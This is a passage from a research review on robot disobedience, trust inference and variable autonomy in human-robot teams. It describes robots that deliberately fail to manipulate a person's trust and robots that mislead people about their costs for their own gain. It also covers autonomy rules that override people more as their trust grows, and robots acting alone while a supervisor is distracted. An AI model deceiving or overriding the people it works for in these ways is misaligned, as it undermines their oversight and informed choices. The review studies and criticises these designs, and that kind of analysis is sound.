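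In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023), the last stage of intelligent disobedience is likewise an attempt to mediate. In its example, a care-home resident asks a robot for his bag because he wants a cigarette. The robot has to work out what he wants and how he plans to get it, compare this with fixed objectives such as his safety, and, if they conflict, try to resolve the conflict with him.

### Who has the last word?

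Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a robot should give reasons for every refusal and that people should be able to override some refusals. Whether they can depends on the reason:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task isn't feasible | no |
| Unsafe for the user | yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | no |
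| Unsafe for the machine | in an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | yes |
| Inefficient | in an emergency |

A user who overrides a robot's refusal must show that she has the authority to do so and must accept liability for the result. Slavkovik and colleagues don't allow overrides when other people are in danger, because those people can't consent to the risk.

The same argument counts against another row of the table. In one of their examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails because doing so is immoral. Under the table, a user could override this refusal by accepting liability, even though the recipients haven't consented either. The table also conflicts with their example of a robot guide dog that refuses to cross because a car is running a red light. They write that the owner should have no choice in this case, even though the danger is to her. Her right to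 choose could sensibly depend on whether she knows about the danger. She can accept the risk if she has been told about the car, but not if she has only been told that the robot won't move.

In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) model the guide dog mathematically. A leader proposes an action, and a follower either carries it out or refuses, which leaves everything as it was. The leader can recognise actions that reach the goal, but only the follower can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The follower gains 1 for refusing a harmful action and loses 1 for refusing a harmless one, so its best strategy is to obey unless the action is harmful. If a safe route to the goal exists, the pair reach the goal when both play optimally.

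The follower's reward can also produce what Hornig and Mirsky call a "safety trap", a set of situations from which the leader can never reach the goal. The leader keeps proposing harmful actions there and the follower earns points for each refusal, so it prefers the trap to the goal. The designer could remove this incentive by penalising the follower for obeying harmful orders instead of rewarding it for justified refusals. A larger limitation of the model is that its environment never changes and its follower recognises every hazard with certainty. A real robot can only estimate the probability of a hazard, so it needs a threshold for refusing and may refuse by mistake.

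### How people react when a robot refuses

A robot's refusal is useful only if people take it seriously. Briggs and Scheutz tested whether they do, using a Nao robot that had supposedly just built a red tower of cans. Participants had to tell it to knock down three towers. When the robot obeyed every order, all participants had it knock down the red one. When it protested, and eventually knelt and sobbed, 12 of 23 left the red tower standing. An experimenter controlled the robot, and it appealed only to its own hard work, so the experiment shows that protest can change what people do, but not that people respond to good reasons. They might be just as easily persuaded by a robot that protested because of a mistaken sensor reading.

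The wording of a refusal also matters. Briggs and colleagues describe a study in which 58 people watched videos of a board game where one player made an improper request of a robot, either for a hint or to look for money in the other player's wallet. The robot either politely asked whether the player should be asking or rebuked the player directly. People found the rebuke too harsh for the hint and liked the robot less for it. They found the polite question somewhat too mild for the wallet request, but this didn't clearly reduce how much they liked the robot.

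Briggs and colleagues also warn against a robot asking for clarification when it should refuse. If someone gives an immoral order and the robot only asks for clarification, it may seem willing to carry the order out, which could influence both the speaker and any bystanders. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) presents a method for orders that are both ambiguous and morally problematic, and participants in its experiment thought a robot using it was more intelligent. The value of asking in the warning network leaves out the effect of seeming willing, so it applies best to doubts about facts, such as whether the person has named the right shelf.

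Two studies from 2025 found that people trust a robot more if it refuses a dangerous order. In *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction* (Briggs and Wasylyshyn, 2025), 55 employees of US naval research centres read about two warehouse robots that were ordered to put a pallet in front of an emergency exit. One obeyed, and the other refused and cited safety regulations. The refusing robot scored higher on all three trust questionnaires. It also scored 3.75 against 2.84 on a single question about trustworthiness, rated from 0 to 5, and 4.38 against 2.86 on intention to rely on the robot, rated from 1 to 7.

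Participants also rated the refusing robot slightly less predictable, which Briggs and Wasylyshyn describe as a penalty for disobedience. The average difference was 0.76 points on an 11-point scale, but answers varied so much that it could easily be due to chance.

In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) asked 54 people, mostly young Ukrainians, to rate a robot's responses to ten risky requests. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern, and 6.20 when it refused and proposed a safer alternative.

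In both studies the requests were plainly dangerous and every refusal was right. But in the warning network, nearly half of the robot's refusals would be mistaken, even though refusing is the better choice each time. People may trust a robot much less after it has turned down several good instructions. Briggs and Wasylyshyn raise this possibility and report that they are collecting data on robots that refuse without good reason or overlook real hazards.

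In Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulations, the robot that prevented more harm also made more mistaken refusals. A robot that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold did so about 11 times per episode. Of these refusals, 91% were justified and about one per episode was mistaken, but 26% of risky commands still ended in harm. A robot trained by reinforcement learning reduced this to 0.5%, but it refused 19 times per episode. Only 78% of its refusals were justified, which left about four mistaken ones per episode.

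In a related test, the researchers removed the trained robot's ability to ask for clarification or propose alternatives. The share of risky commands that ended in harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, and the robot's refusals matched the real risks much less closely. This supports giving robots options besides obeying and refusing, although the simulation's design favours asking, because each clarification halves the typical error in the robot's risk estimate.

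The simulated people's trust in the trained robot was 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the trust formula adds a bonus for every explained refusal and has no penalty for unjustified ones, so the simulation can't show how much trust a robot would lose by refusing too often.

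## How do trust estimates set a robot's level of autonomy?

A robot that weighs the consequences of each possible mistake makes a separate decision about every instruction. Some designers instead give the robot a general autonomy level, which sets how much it decides for itself and changes with a person's trust in the robot.

### Inferring trust from timed messages

*Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023) presents such a system for a search-and-rescue team whose members are far apart. In the paper's scenario, an earthquake has hit several buildings, fires block some entrances, and a gas leak in one building could cause an explosion. Only the robots can detect the gas, put out fires and carry injured people, and only the person can treat injuries.

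The person can ask a robot what it is doing or order it to go to a building. If an order conflicts with the robot's current task, the robot either obeys or replies that another building has priority. Cameras and skin sensors are no use at this distance, so the robot has to infer trust from who sent which message and when.

Li and Zhang use a relational event model, which gives each possible message a rate, the number of times it would occur per minute on average:

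λ = λ₀ exp(θ₁S₁ + θ₂S₂ + …)

Each S is a feature of the situation, and each θ is the coefficient that sets how strongly that feature affects the rate. The four features are how often the sender has sent this kind of message to this receiver, how often the receiver has written back, whether the sender is the human, and how much the sender trusts the receiver. For example, if the coefficient for trust is −1.39, the rate falls to a quarter of its value as trust rises from 0 to 1.

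During practice, people rate their trust, and the system chooses the coefficients that make the recorded messages most probable given those ratings. During the mission, it keeps the coefficients fixed and estimates trust from new messages. It divides the mission into time windows, assumes that trust stays constant within each, and updates its estimate with Bayes' rule after each one.

Silence is also evidence because, for each message, the likelihood contains the rate of that message multiplied by e^(−Δt × total rate), where Δt is the time since the previous message. The exponential is the probability that nobody sent anything during that time.

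In a hypothetical example, a person asks for a robot's status on average 0.5 times a minute if her trust is high and twice a minute if it is low, and both levels are equally likely at first. If she asks nothing for two minutes, the probability that her trust is high is e^(−1) / (e^(−1) + e^(−4)), or about 0.95. If she asks three times in those two minutes, the probability is about 0.24.

None of the four features represents workload, so the robot could mistake a person who is busy treating a victim for one who trusts it. The trust feature also doesn't distinguish questions from orders, so the model can't treat one as a sign of doubt and the other as a sign of reliance.

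The coefficient for trust also has a weak basis. Li and Zhang fitted the model to each participant, who rated only two robots after practice. One robot refused 90% of the orders it disagreed with and the other refused 10%. If a participant sent the first robot more messages, the reason may have been low trust or the need to repeat refused orders.

### Matching autonomy to trust

Li and Zhang define the autonomy level as 1 − α, where α is the probability that the robot follows an instruction that contradicts its own reasoning. At a level of 0.9, the robot overrides the person in nine out of ten disagreements. The matching rule makes this level proportional to the person's estimated trust.

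Because the trust estimate is a probability distribution, the designer must choose a single value to use. This is usually the mean, but Li and Zhang suggest a risk-averse value when safety is critical. One such value is the conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. Suppose the person's trust is 0.9 with probability 0.8 and 0.3 with probability 0.2. The mean is 0.78, but the average over the worst 40% of cases is 0.60, and a robot that used this lower value would obey more often.

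This caution applies only to uncertainty about trust. If the person orders the robot away from a gas leak she doesn't know about, obeying her because her trust is uncertain is more dangerous than disobeying.

A robot that only matched its autonomy to the person's trust would obey nearly every order when distrusted, so Li and Zhang use matching only while the relationship is stable. At the start of a mission, or after something has damaged trust, the robot tries to build trust instead of simply lowering its autonomy. It can explain its decision, ask the person to confirm it, apologise, or report how likely a danger is. They take the division into stable and turbulent periods from a theory of how groups change, but they give no formula for detecting a shift from one to the other.

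### The rescue study

Sixteen students, three of them women, played a simulated rescue game with two robots. After a practice phase, each student played with both a baseline system and the new one, in an order that varied between students. In the baseline, each robot kept a fixed autonomy level based on the student's trust rating after practice. A mission counted as a success if the gas did not explode.

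Nearly every mission succeeded with the new system, significantly more than with the baseline (p < 0.001). The students also sent significantly fewer commands (p < 0.05). Mission duration did not differ significantly, but Li and Zhang measured it only for successful missions, so the comparison leaves out the baseline's failures. The students rated the new system higher on all five questions about working with it, including how much they trusted the robots' awareness of the situation. All 16 would choose it again, though two said people would still need a way to override the robots manually.

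Their request makes sense, because the interface let them send a robot to a building but had no command that the robot would always follow. Under the matching rule, as trust grew, a robot would become less likely to follow the orders that conflicted with its own decisions.

The study can't show that inferring trust caused the improvement, because the new robots also explained their decisions and tried to repair trust. Li and Zhang attribute the result to active trust repair. In one of their sample explanations, the robot reports that it has seen a dangerous condition in a particular building. That information can lead a person to stop sending robots elsewhere, regardless of how much she trusts them.

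Explanations can also change trust directly. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, a long explanation worked best for restoring low trust, while denying responsibility worked best for preventing a loss of trust after a failure.

The baseline was also at a disadvantage because students who gave the robots low ratings after practice then had to use robots that obeyed most contested orders, including orders to leave the gas leak. Robots with a fixed autonomy level of 0.9 might have prevented most of the explosions without estimating trust at all. To separate the effects of autonomy and explanations, a study would need at least four versions of the system, with fixed or changing autonomy, each with and without explanations. Li and Zhang also don't report how closely the inferred trust matched people's own ratings during the missions.

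### What if the person trusts too much?

Under the matching rule, a person who trusts too much gets a robot that overrides her more often, whether or not it is right.

Suppose the robot is right in a share p of its disagreements with a person, and she is right in the rest. If its autonomy level is L, the share of disagreements that end correctly is

L × p + (1 − L) × (1 − p)

The table compares the matching rule with always siding with whoever is right more often. The numbers are invented.

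| Robot is right in | Matching, trust 0.2 | Matching, trust 0.9 | Siding with the more reliable party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of disagreements | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 80% of disagreements | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

In the first row, high trust worsens the results because the robot overrides a person who is usually right. In the second row, low trust makes the robot defer when it should override the person. Matching isn't the best rule even when trust is accurate. If a robot is right 80% of the time and a person's trust in it is exactly 0.8, matching gives correct results in 68% of disagreements, compared with 80% if the robot's choice were always followed.

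Inferring trust from how often a person sends messages could make the problem worse. If trusting people send fewer messages, a person who has stopped paying attention will seem to trust the robot highly. The robot then becomes more autonomous just as she becomes less likely to notice its mistakes. When someone who normally leaves the robot alone suddenly contradicts it, she has probably seen something important, but the matching rule gives her order the least weight.

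Trust is still worth considering when setting a robot's autonomy. Li and Zhang want to avoid surprising people with a robot that has more autonomy than they are ready to accept. A person whose robot keeps overruling her may switch it off, and then its better judgement helps no one. This is a reason to consider how she will react to a refusal, but it doesn't make the refusal correct.

A better design would use separate estimates to decide whether to refuse an order and how to refuse it. The robot would decide whether to refuse by estimating its own reliability, the person's reliability and how serious each mistake would be, much as Milli and colleagues' robot departs from an order only when the evidence favours another action. It would use its estimate of the person's trust to decide how to refuse, for example how much to explain and whether to ask her to reconsider first.

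### When to ask a supervisor for help

In Mangalindan and colleagues' grocery task, the robot uses an estimate of its supervisor's trust to decide when to give up control. It can try to collect an object by itself or ask the supervisor to collect it using a joystick. Asking always earns one point. Trying by itself earns three points if it succeeds, loses four if it fails and earns none if it is interrupted.

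On a hard attempt, the robot succeeds 75% of the time if the supervisor leaves it alone, which is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Allowing for interruptions, which are rare if trust is high (6%) and common if it is low (57%), trying is worth 1.18 points in the first case and 0.54 in the second. Since asking is worth 1, the robot should try only if high trust is likely enough. With a probability b of high trust, the two options are equal when

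1.25 × (0.43 + 0.51b) = 1

which gives b ≈ 0.73.

Mangalindan and colleagues calculated the robot's policy with a POMDP, so the policy also takes later attempts into account. The robot never asks for help on easy attempts. On hard ones, it asks unless the probability of high trust is above about 0.73. A robot that considers only the current attempt has the same threshold, so planning ahead made almost no difference here.

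The fitted changes in trust explain why. Asking for help on a hard attempt never lowers high trust, and it raises low trust to high with probability 0.13. The probability of that rise is 0.64 after a successful hard attempt and 0.12 after a failure or an interruption. Given how often a supervisor with low trust interrupts, trying restores trust about 29% of the time, more than twice as often as asking. But trying also lowers high trust about 10% of the time, and near the threshold these effects almost cancel.

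Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking for help can repair trust because it makes the robot look cautious. The evidence for this is weak, since the estimate of 0.13 has a standard error of 0.17. Asking for help seems to protect trust better than it restores it.

### Testing the policy

Mangalindan and colleagues tested the policy on 20 new participants and used data from 18. Each participant supervised the robot for two rounds, one with this policy and one with a policy that ignored trust. Each round had 20 easy and 20 hard attempts. The policy that ignored trust never asked for help, because supervisors in the first experiment had interrupted only 18% of hard attempts. At that rate, trying earns 1.02 points on average, barely more than asking for help.

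The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 with the policy that ignored trust (p = 0.0007). This gap is surprisingly large. Under the game's rules, a supervisor who never interrupted would score about 81 on average, and the interruption rate from the first experiment implies a score of about 76 for the policy that ignored trust. Perhaps people interrupted more often when the robot never asked for help. Chance may also have contributed, since the failures were random.

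The experiment didn't include a robot that asks for help on every hard attempt. Such a robot would also average about 76, without estimating trust or failing any hard attempt. If a failure can injure someone, this would be the more important comparison.

Average trust, measured with a 14-item questionnaire, was 44.0 before the experiment, 44.9 after the policy that ignored trust and 50.7 after the trust-aware one. The difference between the policies was statistically significant (p = 0.034). However, the questionnaire includes items on how often the robot provides feedback and communicates with people. A robot that asks for help could score higher on these items without seeming more capable.

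This policy handles excessive trust better than the matching rule does, because it also takes the robot's success rate into account. If supervisors interrupted as often as before and only the success rate on hard attempts changed, the threshold for the current attempt would change as follows:

| Success rate when left alone | When the robot should try |
|---|---|
| 70% | never |
| 75% | high trust is more than 73% likely |
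| 80% | high trust is more than 38% likely |
| 95% | always |

Trust affects the decision only if the robot's success rate is between about 72% and 90%. Below that range, the robot asks for help even if the person trusts it completely. This safeguard requires an accurate estimate of the success rate. If the robot's estimate is 80% when the true rate is 60%, it will attempt the task too often, and a supervisor who trusts it will not stop it.

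### When the supervisor is busy

A supervisor often has other work, which affects how closely she watches the robot. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, added a second task in which participants had to keep a cursor inside a moving ball. The model has one hidden variable for trust, T, and another for engagement in the ball task, G. Both are on scales of roughly 0 to 10. With data from 11 students, they estimated the probability that a supervisor leaves the robot alone on a hard attempt:

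P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(0.20T + 0.40G − 2.7)))

At a trust level of 7, the probability that a person leaves the robot alone is 0.87 if their engagement in the ball task is 8 and 0.57 if it is 4. More engaged people therefore leave the robot alone more often, even when they don't trust it more.

Trust after each attempt is 0.92 times the previous value plus a constant that depends on the outcome. On hard attempts, the constant is 0.78 after a success, −0.43 after a failure and 0.52 when the robot asks for help. From a level of 7, a success raises trust to about 7.2, a failure lowers it to 6.0, and asking for help leaves it almost unchanged.

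Mangalindan and Srivastava read the positive constant in their formula as a sign that asking for help can increase trust. The formula multiplies the current trust level by 0.92 and adds 0.52, so asking raises trust when it is below 6.5 and lowers it when it is above 6.5. The average rating after a request for help on a hard attempt was 6.98, so many requests probably came when trust was already too high for asking to raise it.

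The robot plans five attempts ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again. On hard attempts, it always asks the supervisor for help when her engagement in her own task is below 5. At higher engagement, it asks only if trust is low, and the more absorbed she is, the less trust it needs to act alone. It infers trust and engagement from her interruptions and her performance with the ball, rather than asking her for trust ratings.

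Only five people took part in the evaluation. The median score was 65.75 with the new policy and 57 with one that never asked, and the total number of interruptions fell from 23 to 16. Most participants did better with the new policy. If "most" means four of the five, chance alone would produce a result at least this good about 19% of the time, so the evidence is encouraging but weak.

Under this policy, the robot acts alone more readily when the supervisor is absorbed in something else, because she is then less likely to interrupt. This makes sense in the game, where an interruption wastes an attempt and a failure loses four points whether or not anyone is watching. In a real workplace, however, a watchful supervisor might stop an arm before it hits someone. Adding a penalty for failures that nobody is in a position to stop would correct the robot's incentive to act when she is distracted.

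### Two networks for each robot

All of these systems estimate only the person's trust in the robot. Before handing over control, a robot should also estimate whether the person is likely to do better. Webb and Hunt therefore propose two networks for each robot, a "trust-out" network for its trust in its teammates and a "trust-in" network for their trust in it.

The networks are separate because they use different evidence. A teammate's trust in the robot may be falling if she delegates fewer tasks to it, watches it more closely, overrides it or keeps her distance. The robot might then try to repair that trust. If a teammate breaks a safety rule, the robot's trust in her falls, and it might monitor her more closely.

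The proposal builds on *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (Hunt, Baber and colleagues, 2023), whose network divides trust into capability, predictability and integrity. Integrity describes an action in its context rather than a person's character. For example, saving battery is neutral when nobody needs help, but it counts against a robot when a teammate is in danger. Over time, such judgements add up to a reputation.

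The paper's example updates a probability by adding a weight chosen by experts, then adjusts the other states so that everything sums to 100%. This is not Bayes' rule, and it can produce impossible values. In a hypothetical case with a weight of 0.1, four successes would raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.9, and a sixth would push it above 1 unless the program capped it. Bayes' rule avoids this because each further success has less effect as the probability approaches 1. The paper also gives a formula for predicting a state A from a state B, P(A) = P(A and B) / P(A | B), but the right-hand side equals P(B), so anyone who builds the network would need to correct it.

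### Turning measurements into states

Each node in Webb and Hunt's networks has a few discrete states, so the robot has to convert continuous measurements into categories. For example, a robot could average the number of teammates each team member communicates with. Webb and Hunt suggest that in a team of five, an average below 1.5 could count as "sparse" communication, and higher averages as "nominal" or "dense".

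In a team of five, three links between pairs give an average of 1.2 links per person, and four give 1.6. The cut-off between these values happens to be meaningful, because five people need at least four links for a message to reach everyone. But one link and three links both count as sparse, so the Bayesian network doesn't distinguish a team that has almost stopped communicating from one that is a single link short of that minimum. Narrower categories would preserve more information, but each additional state adds probabilities to the tables, and there is little data for estimating them.

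Movement is another possible source of evidence about trust. Webb and Hunt report that in the department-store search for simulated gas leaks, changes in trust were correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. But the interruption, when robots stopped responding, could have lowered trust and disrupted movement separately, so the correlation doesn't prove that movement indicates trust. Before using movement as evidence in a network, researchers would have to check whether the correlation also holds among people whose robots never stopped responding.

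### Handing control back

Webb and Hunt also let the required level of trust change with the task. A slow rover mapping an empty building needs little trust to act alone, while a drone flying near civilians needs much more. If trust falls short, the robot can try to raise it, or people can lower the requirement by taking more control, which Webb and Hunt call variable autonomy. The team should agree before the mission on what triggers a handover, who then takes responsibility, and what the robot has to report.

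In an invented example, the rover needs a trust level of 0.5 to continue alone, and the drone needs 0.9. If a firefighter's trust in each is 0.8, the rover may continue, but the drone must hand over control. The matching rule would give both robots the same autonomy.

Some decisions should go to a person no matter how much they trust the robot. If a robot has to choose between watching a target building and helping evacuate a civilian, Webb and Hunt want it to pass the decision to a human teammate, because choosing between values is a human responsibility.

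Requiring more trust for dangerous tasks doesn't fully prevent excessive trust. If the firefighter's trust in a faulty drone is 0.95, the drone meets the requirement of 0.9 and keeps flying. Webb and Hunt propose "trust dampening" to counter over-trust, such as a warning that a task may exceed the robot's abilities. To give that warning, the robot needs a good estimate of its own reliability (its machine confidence), which neither network is designed to provide. A safer rule would require both enough human trust and enough machine confidence before the robot acts alone.

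Handing over control can also fail if the person is busy, out of radio contact or less reliable than the robot. The trust-out network could help the robot recognise the last of these problems, but Webb and Hunt don't say what the robot should do when trust is low in both directions. In many cases it would have to stop, but a drone can't stay in the air indefinitely.

### What a test would need

Webb and Hunt have designed their framework but not built the complete system, and its networks have no published probability tables. Hunt and colleagues outlined a possible experiment in which people and robots would search a room for hazards by scanning tags. Each scan would use some of a robot's battery, giving the robot a selfish reason not to help. At set intervals, team members would judge whether their teammates were pursuing selfish or team goals. The experiment could show whether the networks'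 estimates of integrity change as people's judgements do.

To test variable autonomy, researchers would need to fix the probability tables, categories and handover thresholds in advance, then measure trust independently of the evidence in the networks. One suitable measure, which Webb and Hunt suggest for future experiments, is whether people choose to delegate a task to the robot or do it themselves. That choice would have to be kept out of the trust-in network during the test, because the network would otherwise be predicting one of its own inputs.

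It would be most informative to compare the robot with one that has no trust networks but gives the same explanations and hands over control whenever a task is dangerous. If both did equally well, the networks would add nothing. Some sessions should also include a robot that becomes unreliable without any visible sign, so that people trust it too much. The researchers could then count how often the robot keeps control when it should hand it over, and how often it interrupts someone for no good reason.

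## What happens when a robot acts to change a person's trust?

A robot that can estimate a person's trust can also plan to change it. It might do easy jobs first so that she lets it attempt a harder one, or make her more careful about a task it will probably get wrong. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, describes a planner that does both.

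### Planning with hidden trust

The planner is called the trust-POMDP. A robot arm and a person clear a table that holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. On each turn the robot reaches for an object, and the person either lets it continue or stops it and moves the object herself. The team scores nothing when she steps in, gains points when the robot succeeds, and loses points when it drops the can or the glass.

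The state of the POMDP consists of the objects that remain, which the robot can see, and the person's trust, which it can't. Trust is a whole number from 1 to 7. After each turn, the new trust level follows a normal distribution with mean m_e θ + k_e, where θ is the old level. The slope m_e and the constant k_e depend on the outcome e, which records the object involved and whether the robot succeeded, failed or gave way to the person.

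Chen and colleagues estimated these numbers from 222 online participants, who watched videos of the robot and answered four questions about trust after every turn. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it tended to fall further when it had been high. After an intervention, trust stayed level or dropped slightly.

The model predicts interventions in two steps. It first uses trust, θ, to calculate the person's belief that the robot will succeed with this object, q = S(γθ + η). S is the same S-shaped function as in OPTIMo, and each object has its own γ and η. The model then applies S to the expected score, q × (points for success) + (1 − q) × (points for failure), to get the probability that the person doesn't intervene. The last two columns of the table follow from this formula.

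| Object | Success | Failure | Leaves robot alone if q = 0.5 | Leaves robot alone if q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

Her belief has little effect on whether she stops the robot at a bottle, but a large effect at the glass. Because a bottle is worth only one point, the formula caps the probability of leaving the robot alone with it at 0.73. Oddly, this means someone certain of success would still stop the robot at 27% of bottles, but only 5% of glasses.

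Including trust improved the fit to people's choices only a little, raising the log-likelihood from −156.4 to −153.4. The model with trust has at least three more parameters, and a common correction that subtracts one from the log-likelihood for each parameter would cancel the gain. People intervened less as their reported trust rose, especially for the glass, which is better evidence that trust affects their choices.

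The planner accounts for how each result will affect the person's later interventions. Suppose a person thinks the robot has a 0.70 chance of lifting the glass safely, and three successes with bottles would raise her estimate to 0.85. The probability that she lets the robot lift the glass without intervening would rise from 0.35 to 0.77. A robot that never drops anything would then earn an average of 2.3 points for the glass at the end of the task, compared with 1.1 at the start, so it should move the bottles first.

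### Bottles before the glass

Chen and colleagues compared this planner with a "myopic" one, which treated people's willingness to intervene as fixed. The myopic robot moved the objects in order of value, starting with the glass, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-POMDP robot typically moved the bottles first and the glass last. One group of participants watched videos online, and another worked with a real arm that they could stop with a button. Neither robot used people's questionnaire answers.

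| | Online study | Real-robot study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 201 | 20 |
| Difference in team score | p = 0.006 | p = 0.004 |
| Size of the difference, in standard deviations | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Reduction in interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
| Reduction in interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |

The trust-POMDP robot scored higher in both studies. The real-robot study had only ten people in each group, so its data are consistent with an effect anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.5 standard deviations.

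Average trust developed similarly under both planners, so the advantage came from attempting the glass later, not from higher final trust. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes affect trust more, which helped the myopic robot catch up. When they fitted separate equations to the first two turns and the last three, the new plan had the robot move the can second, because an early success with the can raised trust more than a late one.

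A robot that always starts with the least fragile object would clear the table in the same order as the trust-POMDP without estimating trust. The studies didn't include such a robot, so they show that the order matters but not that a robot needs a model of trust to choose it.

The robot also never failed, so every intervention was unnecessary and every increase in trust was useful. If the robot in the invented example dropped nine glasses in ten and its model didn't reflect this, moving the bottles first would raise the expected loss on the glass from 2.8 to 6.0 points.

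### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues next simulated a robot whose model included a 90% chance that it would drop the glass. If the person doesn't step in, the team loses 7.8 points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8), so it does better if the person does. When the robot always had to try to succeed, the planner had it attempt the glass first, while trust was still low and the person was most likely to intervene.

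They then let the robot fail deliberately and reduced the value of a bottle to 0.3 points. The planner now started with the can, as a test of the person's trust. If she stopped the robot, her trust was probably low already, and the robot soon went on to the glass. If she left it alone, it dropped the bottles on purpose to make her more careful and tried the glass last. (One passage in the paper swaps the two cases, but the main description has them this way round, and only this version makes sense.)

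Dropping three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points. It is worthwhile if it raises the chance of an intervention on the glass by more than about 12 percentage points (0.9 / 7.8). At the original value of one point per bottle, the chance would have to rise by 38 percentage points, which may be why the researchers lowered the value.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, this planner scored −1.33 on average, and one that only maximised trust scored −1.67. The difference is statistically clear but small, at a tenth of a standard deviation. Both scores are poor, since a robot that cleared the other objects and left the glass for the person would score above zero. The planner did not have that option, and the arm could not speak. Lowering trust helped only because the robot had to attempt a task it should have declined. Mangalindan and colleagues' grocery robot could ask for help, so it did not need to fail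 on purpose.

Chen and colleagues didn't test deliberate robot failures on people. Their model assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them, but a staged failure would do so. Someone who found out might stop treating the robot's results as evidence of its ability, and the changes in trust fitted by the model would no longer apply to that person.

### When the robot and the person want different things

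The table-clearing robot has the same goal as the person. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) analyses cases where the goals differ. The robot knows both goals, but the person has to infer the robot's goal from its actions. In this model, a "trusting" person assumes that the robot acts only to do its task and never to influence her, so trust here concerns the robot's honesty, not its ability.

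In the main example, a person and a robot set a table in two rounds. Each can bring up to two plates per round, but they can't both carry in the same round. Both gain one point for every plate on the table at the end. Carrying u plates in a round subtracts c × u² points for effort, where c is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person.

A robot that isn't trying to mislead anyone gains 2 − 4c from bringing two plates in a round and 1 − c from bringing one, where c is its cost. It does better to bring two if c is below one third, and one if c is between one third and 1. When the robot and the person both have costs below one third, Losey and Sadigh assume that the robot carries the plates. With a cost of 0.2, the robot then brings four plates and scores 4 − 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, while the person brings none and scores 4.

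Now suppose the robot brings only one plate in the first round. A trusting person concludes that its cost is between one third and 1. If she had considered all costs from 0 to 1.5 equally likely, her average estimate becomes two thirds. So she brings two plates herself in the second round, and the robot stops working. The robot scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and she scores 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. The robot has gained 0.4, she has lost 2, and the table is one plate short.

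A person reasons differently if she knows that the robot might hold back. The robot gains by misleading her whenever 3 − c is greater than 4 − 8c, which means c is above one seventh. From a single plate, she can therefore infer only that the cost is between one seventh and 1. With the same even prior, her average estimate is 4/7, still above one third, and she carries the plates anyway. Losey and Sadigh call this person "rational". They also tried a prior that strongly favours low costs.

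| Person | Prior for the robot's cost | Her average estimate | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | even | 0.67 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational | even | 0.57 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Trusting | favours low costs | 0.43 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational | favours low costs | 0.22 | 2.4 | 4 |

Suspicion protects her only in the last row, where she already had good reason to think that carrying plates is easy for the robot. Seeing it bring one plate wouldn't change her mind, so the robot gains nothing by bringing only one and brings all four. A person who has just met the robot has no such knowledge and can be misled even if she reasons perfectly.

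The same tactic can also benefit the person. In a simulation where a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal, the robot first pushed it the wrong way, which persuaded a trusting person to take over. Both did better than when the robot pushed straight towards the goal. But if the simulated person learned nothing from the robot's actions, the tactic could do worse than pushing straight towards the goal. Losey and Sadigh suggest it could be useful in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much can leave a patient passive.

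They tested the idea on ten volunteers who helped a virtual robot balance a pendulum. In some trials the robot deliberately unbalanced the pendulum at the start. In those trials, people spent more time steering (p < 0.001) and the pendulum spent less time upright (p < 0.05). The extra steering is weak evidence that people's trust in the robot had changed, because a falling pendulum needs more correction however much they trust the robot.

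Participants' agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale, although that was still one of its goals. They didn't notice that the robot had misled them, and their ratings of how well they understood it barely changed, from 5.45 to 5.05.

### Following a robot that has just failed

Deliberate failure can only work if people rely less on a robot after watching it fail, as they do in virtual mazes. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked online participants to choose whether to use a robot guide. According to Wagner and colleagues, one round of bad guidance reduced the decision to follow the robot by 50% when the maze represented an emergency, and by 30% when only a one-dollar bonus was at stake.

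The results were very different in a real building. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had a robot lead each participant to a meeting room. An experimenter secretly steered the robot, which either went straight there or first circled in a nearby room. While the participant read an article, the researchers filled the hallway with harmless smoke and set off the fire alarm. When the participant came out, the robot was pointing away from the route they had arrived by, in conflict with an emergency exit sign.

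All 13 people whose robot had performed well followed it. Of the 29 whose robot had gone in circles, 27 followed it or stood beside it. (Robinette gave a slightly different total to R&D World, a trade magazine: 37 people followed, two waited with the robot and three took the marked exit, which makes 39 of 42 instead of 40.)

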